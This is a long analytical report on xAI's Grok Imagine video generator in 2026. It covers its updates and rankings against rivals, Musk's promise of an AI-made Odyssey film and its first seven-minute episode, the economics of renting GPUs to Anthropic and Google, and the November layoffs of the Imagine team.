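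xAI said API access was "coming soon", and the model appeared in the developer documentation on 11 August, according to Tech Dev Notes. Developers could at first make only five requests a minute. On 28 August the group raised the number of source pictures in one edit from three to five and added two wide formats, one of them meant for cinema.

The last dated release in the app before November came on 5 September. BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) reported that the Imagine agent had reached the web, iPhones and Android phones, and now used Image 2.0 to make stories more coherent and keep separate shots consistent. BASENOR described Image 2.0 as the engine of the video model, but the developer guide suggests that the image model only makes the stills, which Video 1.5 then animates.

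After that, xAI's release notes through October mention Imagine only in announcing the retirement of an old model. On 2 September, xAI gave developers two months' notice that it would withdraw the image model it had opened to them in May and send their requests to Image 2.0 at a lower price. It released the language model Grok 4.7 on 21 September and a new voice model on 14 October.

That gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the release notes are incomplete. They have no entry for the June launch of Video 1.5, the arrival of Image 2.0 in the API, or Video 1.5 Lite, a cheaper video model that xAI's *Image & Video Overview* marked as "New" on 13 November. Lite started at 2 cents a second, or $1.20 a minute, and reached 1080p only by upscaling 720p video. Lite, the extra reference pictures and the pinned frames may each have come out in September, October or early November. So the group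 may well have kept working on video through the autumn, but it announced no successor to Video 1.5.

### How Imagine compared with its rivals

When the preview came out in June, The Decoder named Google's Veo and Seedance, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, as its direct competition. WinBuzzer's *AI VIdeo* (2026) considered the 720p cap Imagine's main limit, since several rivals already offered 1080p. The July update closed that gap about six weeks later.

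Imagine still trailed Google in resolution and clip extension. Google's *Veo 3.1 Lite preview* lists 4K video and clip extension as features that the cheap Lite model lacks but other models in the current Veo 3.1 family have. A 4K frame has four times as many pixels as a 1080p frame. To extend a clip, Imagine users had to go back to the model from the start of the year. These differences matter little for clips watched on a phone, but they matter more for the cinema-style films that Musk had begun to promote.

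Imagine also lost much of its price advantage. At the February prices in *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, version 1.0 was 65% cheaper than Veo 3.1 and cost the same as Kling 2.5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, while including sound. Against the same February prices, Video 1.5 at 720p was only 30% cheaper than Veo and cost twice as much as Kling. Imagine's own price rose, but the exact gaps are uncertain because rivals may have changed their prices by the summer. Lite, a simpler model, later gave developers a cheap option again.

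On leaderboards Imagine stayed near the top, at least on the dates for which there are figures.

| Date in 2026 | Ranking | Imagine's position |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | Artificial Analysis, both video rankings | First |
| Early February | LM Arena, image-to-video and text-to-video | First and fourth |
| Early June | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video | First |
| 7 August | Arena, image generation and image editing | Second in both |
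| 10 August | Arena, image generation | Behind Microsoft, which took second place |

LM Arena is now called Arena. The last two rows show how briefly a high ranking can last. Three days after xAI advertised second place for Image 2.0, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced that Microsoft's model had taken second place in image generation, ahead of xAI, Google and Meta. The model had gained 79 points over its predecessor. The June result for video dates from the first days after release, so it shows that Video 1.5 was competitive then, but not that it still led in October, after four months without a successor.

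### Was it "epic"?

On 25 March, Musk promised that "the next @Grok Imagine release will be epic". Taken literally, this meant Quality mode, an optional image setting that came out nine days later, and "epic" is hard to defend as a description of it. But Bloomberg Law understood Musk to mean the video generator, as most readers probably did in the week of Sora's closure. If so, the promise applied to Video 1.5.

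The best case for Musk is that his company kept improving the product after OpenAI gave up on its own. Video 1.5 entered a blind ranking in first place, generated clips much faster and addressed the poor lip synchronisation that reviewers had noticed. It also brought 1080p and a much better way to keep a character recognisable from shot to shot, if the July update counts as part of the same release. Character consistency matters more than a leaderboard score to anyone telling a story, because inconsistent faces were among the main obstacles to longer films. The company also released two new image models and an agent in five months.

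Video 1.5 arrived almost three months after the promise, needed a starting picture and kept version 1.0's limits on length and resolution. Viewers would have preferred it to its predecessor only slightly more often than not, and developers paid twice as much for it at 720p. It later reached 1080p, which rivals already offered, but the length limit did not change. On 26 October, *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (Loupia, 2026) still described Imagine's output as 15-second clips. The seven-minute film it covered would have needed at least 28 of them.

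The case against calling the release "epic" is stronger if the word means that it changed what people could do with the product. Version 1.0 had taken Imagine from the back of the field to the front in six months, while Video 1.5 only kept it there for a while. The most valuable features came in the next update, which Musk's March post had not mentioned. A fair description of Video 1.5 would be a good upgrade to a competitive product, at a higher price.

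## The promise of full-length films by the end of 2026

Musk had promised films made with Grok Imagine well before March. On 6 October 2025, when the tool was two months old, he wrote that Grok would make a movie "that is at least watchable" before the end of 2026 and "really good movies in 2027". According to Ganguly's *Grok will make a watchable movie before the end of next year*, he was resharing a post in which the popular account X Freeze praised Imagine's "realistic movie scenes". PC Gamer reported that he also promised a "great" AI-made video game by the end of 2026 around the same time.

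Musk repeated the film promise on 17 June 2026, the day after the general release of Video 1.5. xAI had posted a trailer for an imaginary film of Homer's *Odyssey*, and he shared it with the words "Full movies by the end of this year", in a post that Tomorrow's World Today reproduces. This time he didn't mention quality or say whether he meant that someone would have finished a film by then or only that Imagine would be able to make one. Teslarati's *Elon Musk predicts Grok will start to challenge Hollywood* took him to mean that Imagine would be able to make one.

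Musk made the most specific version of this promise on 22 July, days after Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey* reached cinemas. He wrote that Imagine would make a "full-length movie of The Odyssey" that was "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer" before the year ended, according to *Elon Musk says his Grok Imagine AI platform will make ‘historically accurate’* (2026), a CNN report published by NBC Palm Springs. He linked to a three-minute scene made with Imagine. Musk had been attacking Nolan for weeks, largely for casting the Black actress Lupita Nyong'o as Helen of Troy, and the promise partly continued that quarrel.

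Hours earlier, an X user had suggested that Musk give Mel Gibson $100 million to film the poem with dialogue in Homeric Greek. Musk replied, "I'm down." That would be a separate film, so it doesn't affect whether he kept his promise about Imagine.

| Date | Musk's promise | What would meet it by 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 | A movie that is "at least watchable" | Any film that people are willing to sit through |
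| 17 June 2026 | "Full movies by the end of this year" | Several finished films, or perhaps only a tool that can make them |
| 22 July 2026 | A full-length *Odyssey*, "historically accurate" and true to Homer | One finished film of that title |

The July promise is the easiest to check because it specifies the story, the tool and the deadline. "Historically accurate" is much harder to judge, because a film can get Bronze Age ships and armour right, but the poem also has gods and monsters. In a reply quoted by tbreak, one user pointed out that it has a cyclops.

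### The trailer and the three-minute scene

People made both of the *Odyssey* clips Musk shared, although he wrote that Imagine "will make" the film, as if the tool would work alone. Teslarati credits the June trailer to a creator named David Thompson, while xAI credited it to the X account @heavypulp. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Aims For 'Historically Accurate' AI-Generated Odyssey Movie* (2026) credits the July scene to a creative studio called Heavy Pulp, so the same person or studio probably made both.

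The trailer runs a little over two minutes and has 36 shots in the style of a 1970s Hollywood epic. It shows armies, galloping horses and a grieving warrior who gives a speech on a rocking ship. Teslarati praised the consistency of the shots and the believable weight of moving bodies. Tomorrow's World Today also found that faces stayed the same and the sound matched the action, though it called the audio "not perfect yet".

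A trailer suits this technology unusually well. The shots last about three and a half seconds on average, so a face has little time to change, and viewers expect a trailer to jump between places. Thompson also had to supply a starting picture for every clip, because at its release Video 1.5 couldn't start from text alone or use reference pictures. Much of the consistency that reviewers admired must therefore have come from how he made and chose those pictures. He also ordered the shots and decided where each one began and ended. The trailer shows what a skilled user could achieve, but the number of clips he threw away is not public, so it's unclear how easily he achieved it.

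The July scene, between Odysseus and the nymph Calypso, was closer to what a film requires. Because clips are limited to 15 seconds, three minutes of video takes at least 12 of them, and the same two characters must stay recognisable throughout. The Free Press Journal describes a figure in gold armour on a beach, with a fleet anchored behind him. In Homer's poem, Odysseus reaches Calypso's island alone after losing all his ships. If the fleet belongs to that part of the story, the clip Musk chose to illustrate a film "true to the art of Homer" departs from the poem.

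### What a 100-minute film would cost

A 100-minute film is made up of 600 ten-second clips. At version 1.0's price of $4.20 a minute, generating every clip once costs $420 in total. Not every attempt produces a usable clip, so a more realistic budget might allow twenty attempts at each, or $8,400. The table repeats the calculation for the newer model.

| Model and resolution | One attempt at each clip | Twenty attempts at each clip |
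|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, 720p | $420 | $8,400 |
| Video 1.5, 720p | $840 | $16,800 |
| Video 1.5, 1080p | $1,500 | $30,000 |

These figures are somewhat low, because few film shots last ten seconds. If the average shot lasts five seconds and each one needs its own ten-second clip, the film takes 1,200 clips and every figure in the table doubles. Even then, twenty attempts at 1080p would cost $60,000, compared with the $100 million suggested by the user who proposed the Gibson film. GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy* reports that after the July promise, X offered three prizes of up to $100,000 for prompts that showed off Imagine's video and voice features. SpaceX owns the tool, so it doesn't have to pay the list price.

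Time isn't a serious obstacle either. Twenty attempts at each of 600 clips would produce about 33 hours of footage, which an editor could watch once in a working week. At the speed xAI gave for Video 1.5 Fast, generating all 12,000 clips one after another would take about six days, but a studio could run many requests at once. The largest cost would probably be the wages of the people who write, direct and edit the film.

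### What more attempts can and can't fix

Cheap attempts solve one kind of problem completely. Suppose each attempt has a chance q of being good enough to use, and that the attempts are independent. After twenty attempts, the expected number of the 600 clips that still have no usable version is

600 × (1 − q)^20

If one attempt in five is usable, about 7 clips are still missing. If only one in ten is usable, about 73 are missing, but making sixty attempts per clip reduces that to about one. At 1080p the extra attempts would cost $60,000, still a small sum for a film. A film-maker can therefore overcome bad luck by paying for more attempts, but this won't help if the model can't do what a scene needs, because q is then close to zero.

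A longer film also lowers q, because each new clip has to match more of what came before. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* called a coherent feature "a much bigger challenge" than the impressive short clips that AI tools already made. A trailer can use a clip of a man on a ship if it looks good, but in a feature he must also be recognisably the same man as in a scene an hour earlier, on the same ship and with the same voice.

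Reference pictures, added in July, help most with faces, but they limit clips to 720p, one ninth the pixels of 4K. Places are harder to keep consistent than faces. If a reference shows a ship from the left and the next shot is from the right, the model has to generate the unseen side, which may look different each time.

Dialogue is probably the hardest part. At about 150 words a minute, a 15-second clip holds fewer than 40 words of speech, and a two-minute conversation needs at least eight clips. Imagine starts each clip from only the prompt and a few pictures, so a character's anger or tiredness may not carry over from one line to the next as it would with an actor. Imagine's preset voices can keep a character sounding the same, but they don't ensure that the character's mood develops sensibly across eight clips. A film-maker can record real actors and add their voices afterwards, but the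 characters' lips then have to match the recording.

Video 1.5's lack of editing control makes these problems worse. If Odysseus delivers a line well but wears the wrong cloak, the film-maker can't change only the cloak. They have to generate the clip again and lose the performance, or use the older model, which can edit only short clips. On an ordinary film set, the director would ask the actor to change cloaks and repeat the line.

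### Seven minutes in October

The first instalment of *Odyssey* came out on 23 October. Musk had promised a film, but the Grok Imagine account on X called the seven-minute video "Episode 1 of our Odyssey series" and credited a "creative collaboration" with the director Dev Walker and Wonder Studios (bdnews24.com, *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’*, 2026). The announcement did not say how many episodes there would be, and neither SpaceX's AI group nor Wonder Studios answered Fortune's questions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*, 2026).

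Wonder Studios is a professional company that aims to become the AI equivalent of A24, an independent film company. Film-maker Justin Hackney and entrepreneur Xavier Collins founded it in 2025, and it has raised more than $15 million. Walker specialises in making films with AI. They edited the episode from Imagine footage, according to Loupia. The episode is a better test of Imagine than anything an ordinary user could post, because its weaknesses are unlikely to come from inexperience with the tools. The Imagine account offered to publish a full breakdown of the production if viewers wanted one, which could have shown how many attempts the episode took and how much work the team did outside Imagine.

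Most of the published reaction was harsh. Euronews' *'Pure garbage'* (2026) quoted viewers who called the video "garbage" and a waste of money, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk's answer to Christopher Nolan's Odyssey* called it "a spectacular failure". Some viewers saw the episode as a step forward for AI video. Online comments are weak evidence of its quality, since many people had an opinion of Musk's quarrel with Nolan before they watched.

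TechCrunch's review is more useful because the reviewer found the visuals better than expected. Some moments could have passed for real actors on a real sea, and the episode was more convincing than other AI videos Musk had recently posted. But the reviewer complained that nothing in it gave viewers a reason to care. According to a detailed summary on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *AI版《奥德赛》首七分钟发布，外媒评价：不如诺兰版有艺术性* (2026), the narrator's background story seemed endless, and then one bearded face after another shouted stiff lines. The reviewer had stayed attentive through Nolan's almost three-hour film, but less than halfway through the episode was checking how much of it remained.

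Several of the complaints match the tool's limits. One viewer wrote on X that the hard cuts made it more obvious where the makers had used different prompts, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. GamesRadar+ criticised "stilted line deliveries" and "uncanny AI actors". Other faults, such as too much narration, may come from the script rather than the tool. Outsiders can't easily tell which is responsible, because a writer who knows that the tool handles conversation badly has a good reason to rely on a narrator.

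The episode also covers very little of the *Odyssey*. GamesRadar+ describes the episode's subject as Odysseus' first journey to Troy, but Homer's poem opens about ten years after the city fell.

Nolan calls himself a technology sceptic and has said that he had never seen a technology "so completely rejected by the public" as AI, according to bdnews24.com. His film was shot in six countries with a cast and crew of thousands. Wonder Studios' business, by contrast, depends on a small team being able to make films people want to watch without such a production.

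### The promise on 6 December

As of 6 December there was no public sign of a full-length Imagine film, of the *Odyssey* or any other story. There was also no public sign of a second episode, a production schedule or any later comment from Musk changing the deadline. He had shared the first episode on X in October. The deadline was still 25 days away, so he had not yet broken the promise.

At the pace so far, a full-length film by the end of the year is unlikely. The seven minutes appeared 93 days after the July promise. To reach 100 minutes by 31 December, the makers would have to release another 93 minutes in 25 days, which is about 50 times as fast. "Full-length" could mean something shorter, though. Under Oscar rules, any film longer than 40 minutes is a feature, which would take about five more episodes like the first. Walker and Wonder Studios may also have finished scenes that they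 haven't released.

In mid-November, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that about 60 people who worked on Imagine had lost their jobs. The cuts didn't rule out the *Odyssey*, since an outside director and studio made the first episode and the tool was still available. But they made a major improvement to Imagine before the deadline less likely, so the filmmakers would probably have to finish the film with the existing model.

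The October 2025 promise is easier to keep because it doesn't specify a story. A watchable feature completed with Imagine by any film-maker by 31 December would satisfy it, even if the *Odyssey* never gets a second episode.

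## How computing power and staff moved away from Imagine, May to October 2026

On 6 May 2026, the day xAI opened Imagine's new image model to developers, Anthropic, whose chatbot Claude competes with Grok, announced that it would rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 held more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and SpaceX's AI group was moving its training work to a newer site, Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The deal gave SpaceX a market price for its chips that it could compare with Imagine's earnings.

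### What Anthropic and Google agreed to pay

By 12 June, when SpaceX published its final prospectus, the Anthropic deal covered about 325,000 GPUs across both sites for $1.25 billion a month. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares those terms with the much larger ones Anthropic disclosed on 26 October in its own IPO prospectus. Google had signed a separate contract on 5 June, which *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes from SpaceX's filing.

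| | Anthropic, terms in June | Anthropic, terms in October | Google, terms in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | about 325,000 | not given | about 110,000 |
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion, from December | $920 million, from October |
| End of term | May 2029 | during 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total over the full term | $44 to $46 billion | up to $120.5 billion | about $30.4 billion |

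Both customers paid less while SpaceX was still bringing their chips into service. If SpaceX had not supplied all the GPUs it had agreed to provide Google by 30 September, it had one more month to do so. If it still fell short, Google could end the agreement immediately or keep the GPUs it had and pay proportionally less, according to Virginia Business.

The totals assume that nobody cancels. SpaceX says its computing contracts typically last three years and let either side cancel on 90 days' notice. Under the June terms, Anthropic or SpaceX could give that notice after three months. The October terms moved the earliest notice dates to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so Anthropic can't leave the first agreement before early April.

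Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short notice period, writing on 28 May, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." On 1 June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to SpaceX's own models.

Anthropic's June terms work out to about $3,850 per GPU per month, and Google's to about $8,360. The filings don't explain the difference. One likely reason is the mix of hardware, since Colossus 1 includes H100 chips, which are much older and slower than Nvidia's latest.

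### What the segment's first profit leaves out

Rent substantially changed the accounts of SpaceX's AI segment within two quarters. The second-quarter figures below come from SiliconANGLE (2026), and the third-quarter results come from SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the regulator for July to September.

| AI segment in 2026, billions of dollars | January to March | April to June | July to September |
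|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Of which rent for computing power | none yet | 1.6 | at least 5.0 |
| Operating income or loss | −2.47 | −1.26 | +0.43 |

The AI segment made its first profit, $431 million, in the third quarter. The rent figure for that quarter is an estimate. SpaceX disclosed that one buyer of computing power, "Customer B", supplied 34.5% of the company's total revenue, or about $5.03 billion. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that Customer B was Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). If so, Anthropic supplied two thirds of the AI segment's revenue.

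The remaining $2.5 billion includes advertising on X, subscriptions, data licensing, API sales and Google's reduced payments for July to September, so it doesn't show how much Grok or Imagine earned. It may also include sales of Cursor, the AI coding tool, because SpaceX had agreed to buy its maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion and expected to complete the purchase that quarter.

The second quarter gives a better idea of how the products were doing. Excluding rent, the segment took in about $0.96 billion, up roughly 17% from $0.82 billion in the first quarter. X's advertising or Grok's subscriptions could account for all of that increase.

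The segment's profit is even less informative about Imagine than its revenue. Without Anthropic's $5.03 billion, the segment would have lost up to $4.6 billion in the third quarter. The loss would have been somewhat smaller than that because idle chips use less electricity, but SpaceX would still have borne the cost of buying them. Imagine could have made or lost $100 million that quarter without noticeably changing the segment's result.

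### "Revenue per GPU, not benchmarks"

In August Musk renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". By late November he had told staff, "The only thing that matters for competitiveness is revenue per GPU, not benchmarks," as Ehsan reported in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (2026). He warned that a company that can't pay for its GPUs will either "go bankrupt" or "become a computer rental company". He has also asked engineers to justify their use of expensive chips.

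Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, adds that Musk threatened to treat wasting powerful chips as a betrayal of the team. Both articles summarise the same New York Times report of 23 November, which relied on three people familiar with the matter, so neither independently confirms the other. Neither dates the remark about revenue per GPU. SpaceX did not comment.

Revenue per GPU is income divided by the number of chips used to earn it. Musk's rule put Imagine at a disadvantage, because its best public evidence of success was its place on preference leaderboards, and a first place now mattered only if it brought in paying customers.

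Ehsan reads the message as an argument for renting out chips until Grok catches up with its rivals. That follows from the measure, but Musk's wording supports it less, because he listed becoming a rental company alongside bankruptcy as a penalty for failure. He seems to have been telling employees that their products had to earn enough to keep their chips. Under either reading, a product that used many GPUs and brought in little money was at risk.

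Musk made a similar calculation at a staff meeting that SpaceX posted on X in August. He predicted that 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity could bring in $300 billion to $500 billion a year, or $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Hong (2026), in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’*. SpaceX ended September with 1.7 gigawatts, and its third-quarter AI revenue, including X's advertising, was equivalent to about $18 billion a year per gigawatt. To reach Musk's forecast, SpaceX would have to earn far more from each chip.

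The measure has two flaws when applied to a product like Imagine. A GPU that is training the next model brings in no revenue until the model comes out, so a manager who followed the rule literally would never train anything. A manager can also raise a subscription product's revenue per GPU by taking chips away. If a product brings in $30 million a month in subscriptions and uses 10,000 GPUs, its monthly revenue per GPU is $3,000. If it then loses half the GPUs and subscribers put up with longer waits, the figure doubles to $6,000, although the product has become worse. Subscribers may leave later, but revenue per GPU won't fall until they do.

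### How a profitable product can lose to a tenant

In March Musk had said that Imagine had a positive gross margin. The rental contracts made that a much lower standard than it sounds.

Suppose a GPU costs $2,000 a month in electricity, building space and wear (an invented figure). If it makes Imagine clips that bring in $5,000, SpaceX keeps $3,000, a gross margin of 60%. If Google rents the same GPU for $8,360, SpaceX keeps $6,360, which is the opportunity cost of using the GPU for Imagine. Imagine is profitable in this example, but every GPU it uses leaves SpaceX $3,360 a month worse off than renting it to Google would.

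If direct costs are the same whether a GPU runs Imagine or is rented out, Imagine has a positive gross margin when it earns more than $2,000 a month per GPU, but it earns more than renting only above $8,360. Between those amounts, Musk's March statement would be true, but SpaceX would still make more money by closing Imagine and renting out the GPUs.

This reasoning applies only if a customer is waiting for the chips, because using an idle GPU has no opportunity cost. In its May prospectus, SpaceX described the Anthropic deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity". By November, demand seemed to exceed supply. Musk said that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts, according to Faisal, and that Google also wanted more capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). As the seller, Musk had an interest in describing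 demand as high, but Anthropic had more than doubled its monthly commitment between June and October.

### How much video a GPU would have to sell

The rent and Imagine's list prices make it possible to estimate how much video each chip would need to sell.

Google's contract with SpaceX sets a price of $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $8,360 per GPU, and EconoTimes still gave those contract figures on 28 November. The New York Times put Google's payments at about $800 million a month. Dividing that by 110,000 gives about $7,270 per GPU, but the two figures probably don't describe the same capacity. If Google was paying $800 million because SpaceX had delivered fewer chips, the contract would reduce the total in proportion, and the rent per GPU would still be $8,360. The calculation below therefore uses $8,360 a month, or about $279 a day.

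| Imagine model and API price per minute | Minutes to sell per GPU per day to match Google's rent | Minutes to match Anthropic's June rent |
|---|---|---|
| Video 1.5 Lite, $1.20 | 232 | 107 |
| Older model at 720p, $4.20 | 66 | 31 |
| Video 1.5 at 720p, $8.40 | 33 | 15 |
| Video 1.5 at 1080p, $15.00 | 19 | 9 |

At $7,270 a month, the older model would need to sell 58 minutes a day instead of 66.

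Whether a GPU can make that much video depends on how many GPUs work on each clip. If P is the price per minute, L the clip's length in seconds, T the seconds needed to make it, u the share of the day spent on clips that someone buys, and N the number of GPUs each clip occupies, then:

daily revenue per GPU = 1,440 × P × (L / T) × u / N

The 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. xAI said Video 1.5 Fast makes a six-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds. At that speed, a group of GPUs working without a break makes 3,456 clips a day, or 346 minutes of video. If customers buy every clip at $8.40 a minute, Imagine earns at least as much as Google's rent if each clip uses no more than about 10 GPUs. At $4.20 a minute the limit is about 5 GPUs, or 6 if the rent is $7,270. The older model, which sold at $4.20, took more than 40 seconds per clip, so its limit was about 3.

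xAI has not disclosed how many GPUs a clip occupies, and that isn't the only unknown. The 25 seconds applies to the Fast version in the app, while developers pay $8.40 for the full model. If the full model takes 100 seconds, the limit falls from about 10 GPUs to between 2 and 3. Demand also varies during the day, and if chips spend half their time waiting for orders, the limit halves again. Google pays for its GPUs whether or not it is using them.

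The biggest problem is that most users don't pay by the minute. At the rate xAI announced with version 1.0, Imagine made about 3.7 billion videos a quarter. Even if Imagine had brought in all of the AI segment's first-quarter revenue, including X's advertising, it would have earned only 22 cents per video. At that revenue, with each video taking 40 seconds to generate, Imagine would match Google's rent only if each video used fewer than two GPUs.

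If Imagine earned a tenth of the segment's revenue, a more realistic share, each clip brought in about two cents. One GPU would then have to make about six clips every 40 seconds to cover its rent. A GPU can work on several clips at once, but each clip then usually takes longer.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the rent SpaceX lost by using GPUs for Imagine's free and subscription clips. If each clip kept one GPU busy for 40 seconds, 41 million clips a day would fully occupy about 19,000 GPUs. Those GPUs would rent for about $160 million a month at Google's rate, or about $73 million at Anthropic's June rate. For comparison, the AI segment's total revenue averaged $273 million a month in the first quarter. The real number of GPUs could be lower, since many users probably made clips at 480p, or several times higher if each clip needs more than one chip.

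API sales at list price may therefore have earned as much per chip as renting the chips out. The clips that ordinary users made in the app very probably earned less, and they seem to have been most of Imagine's output.

### The case for keeping the chips on Imagine

Most of SpaceX's rental income comes from two customers and can stop at short notice, whereas a successful product can keep growing. Ehsan points out that these customers' payments also help fund the models that compete with Grok. Google's Veo competes directly with Grok in video, although it's not known whether Google uses SpaceX's chips for Veo.

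Unlike a rental contract, a product also gives its owner data on which clips users keep and discard, which engineers can use to train a better model. People who subscribe for the videos may keep their subscriptions for the chatbot. If Musk was right that AGI depends on video understanding and generation, some of the work on Imagine would have value beyond the product's revenue.

These arguments have limits, because a subscriber can usually leave sooner than Anthropic can, and rivals quickly overtake a leading model, as Microsoft did three days after xAI advertised Image 2.0's second place. SpaceX could also rent the chips to someone else if Anthropic left. But Anthropic and Google are most likely to leave when demand for AI computing is falling, and other companies may not want the chips then either. SpaceX would then need its own products to earn anything from them.

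Once the initial periods have ended, SpaceX can take back the GPUs it has rented out in 90 days, but rebuilding a team of video researchers would probably take much longer, especially if rivals had hired them. That is a good reason to keep the researchers and enough chips to train new models. It is a weaker reason to use thousands of GPUs for clips that bring in a few cents each, because SpaceX could learn what users prefer from a small fraction of 41 million videos a day.

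### People leave and projects close

SpaceX's AI group was losing people before the rental income arrived. By mid-May, more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on the Grok models had left since SpaceX bought xAI in February, according to several people who spoke to The Information for *The SpaceXAI Exodus*. Some resigned, and the company fired or laid off others. Meta and Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, hired some of them. The count excludes the co-founders, and because it covers Grok as a whole, it doesn't show how many people Imagine lost.

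The group then narrowed its focus. In September it closed its AI companions project, which made chatbots to serve as virtual friends. It also moved engineers from Digital Optimus, a project to build AI workers, to Grok's core features, Ehsan reported. By far the largest commitment was to coding, through the $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker.

These changes fit Musk's revenue rule, but the rule may not have caused them. Executives had already called coding a priority in February, months before Anthropic rented anything, and the company was behind its rivals, which gave it another reason to concentrate on its main model. Imagine lasted longer than the companions project. It received two major updates in the summer, and The Information didn't report the layoffs of about 60 people on the Imagine team until mid-November.

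### Where Imagine's computing power went

According to one account of the layoffs, Imagine's share of the group's computing power had already shrunk by then. SpaceX has never published that share, so outsiders can't tell when it began to shrink or how much it shrank.

Imagine's smaller share of computing power doesn't necessarily mean it had fewer chips, because SpaceX's AI capacity grew from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of June to 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. If Imagine used 10% of the capacity in June (an invented figure) and kept the same GPUs, its share would have fallen to about 8% by September. The reduction could have directly slowed Imagine's work only if it also lost chips.

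If Imagine did lose chips, they may have stayed inside SpaceX. The company was training its next large language model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 in May, according to its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX also said in the prospectus that it had "sufficient capacity" for both its own models and its rental contracts (*SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*).

A rough estimate supports SpaceX on this, at least for the summer. Colossus 1 had a little over 300 megawatts for its 220,000 GPUs. At the same power per GPU, the 435,000 GPUs in the June contracts would need about 600 megawatts, less than half of SpaceX's capacity at the time. Newer chips draw more power, so the true figure is probably higher. SpaceX's spare capacity will also have shrunk since then, because Anthropic's monthly payment is due to reach about two and a half times the June level in December.

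The reporting does not establish that any of Imagine's chips went to Anthropic or Google. The rental contracts gave SpaceX a strong financial reason to take chips from Imagine, but SpaceX could equally have used those chips to train Grok 5 or its coding models.

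## The November 2026 team cuts

On Friday 13 November, The Information reported that SpaceX's AI group, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, had laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine "in the past week". The report, which cited unnamed people familiar with the situation, described them as most of the team. The layoffs therefore happened between about 6 and 13 November, two to three weeks after the first episode of the *Odyssey* came out.

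Two Chinese news sites summarised the report that evening. SpaceX kept only a few employees to run the product, according to 界面 (Jiemian), in *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026). The tool was still open to users, but its future was uncertain without a dedicated development team. 钛媒体 (TMTPost), in *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, gave the same account but dated the layoffs to "last week", which on a Friday would normally mean 2 to 8 November. The English wording is the better guide to the date because both sites worked from it, which also means that neither independently confirms the story.

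The New York Times reported on 23 November that Mike Nicolls, the president of the AI group, had announced the end of the 60-member team. It quoted a memo in which he referred to "critical business priorities". That phrase is the closest thing to an official reason, but it could cover almost any business decision.

SpaceX did not comment on the New York Times article, and as of early December neither the company nor Musk appears to have publicly explained the cuts. In February, by contrast, Musk confirmed layoffs on the day he announced the reorganisation.

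### Sixty or seventy people, most of the team or all of it

In a third account, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI wrote that SpaceX had dismissed its whole multimodal team of about 70 people. A multimodal model works with more than one kind of data, such as text, pictures and sound.

| Account | Number | How much of the team |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, 13 November | Around 60 people laid off | Most of the Imagine team |
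| The New York Times, 23 November | A team of 60 | The whole team, as a unit |
| QbitAI | About 70 people dismissed | The whole multimodal team |

The two American accounts are easy to reconcile. If 60 people left and a few stayed, the team had slightly more than 60 members, which a reporter could round to 60. Nicolls could also have ended the team without dismissing everyone, since those who remained could run Imagine from another part of the group.

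QbitAI's figure of 70 is harder to interpret. It may be the size of the team before the layoffs, not the number of people dismissed. It may also include people outside Imagine. SpaceX's job advertisements make it likely that the Imagine team would be confused with another. xAI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for the team that built Imagine's models, describes the job as "a multimodal engineer on the Imagine Model Team". But the company also advertised jobs on a separate "multimodal team", whose work included getting Grok to understand pictures, video and sound. A writer who heard that SpaceX had dismissed its "multimodal engineers" could have taken that to mean either group.

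The figure of about 60 is better supported. The Information cited insiders, and the New York Times cited a memo from a named executive and three people familiar with the matter, though the Times may have taken the number from The Information's earlier report. QbitAI is the only source for the claim that SpaceX dismissed everyone who worked on multimodal models.

Sixty people would have been less than 6% of the workforce in February, when Musk said the company had more than 1,000 employees. Longport had reported in March that other people from Imagine had lost their jobs in 2026. The team still released Video 1.5 after those layoffs, but the November cuts left no dedicated team to build a successor.

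### Who offers which explanation

| Explanation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Coding tools and Grok Bot took priority | Insiders who spoke to The Information |
| Chips earn more when SpaceX rents them out | Outside inference from the rental contracts and from remarks by Musk that insiders reported |
| Rivals had moved ahead | Insiders' accounts of what Musk said about his AI company in general; applying it to video is an outside inference |
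| The product carried legal risk | Outside inference from the investigations and lawsuits |
| SpaceX meant to rebuild the team | Outside inference from the job advertisement that QbitAI reported |

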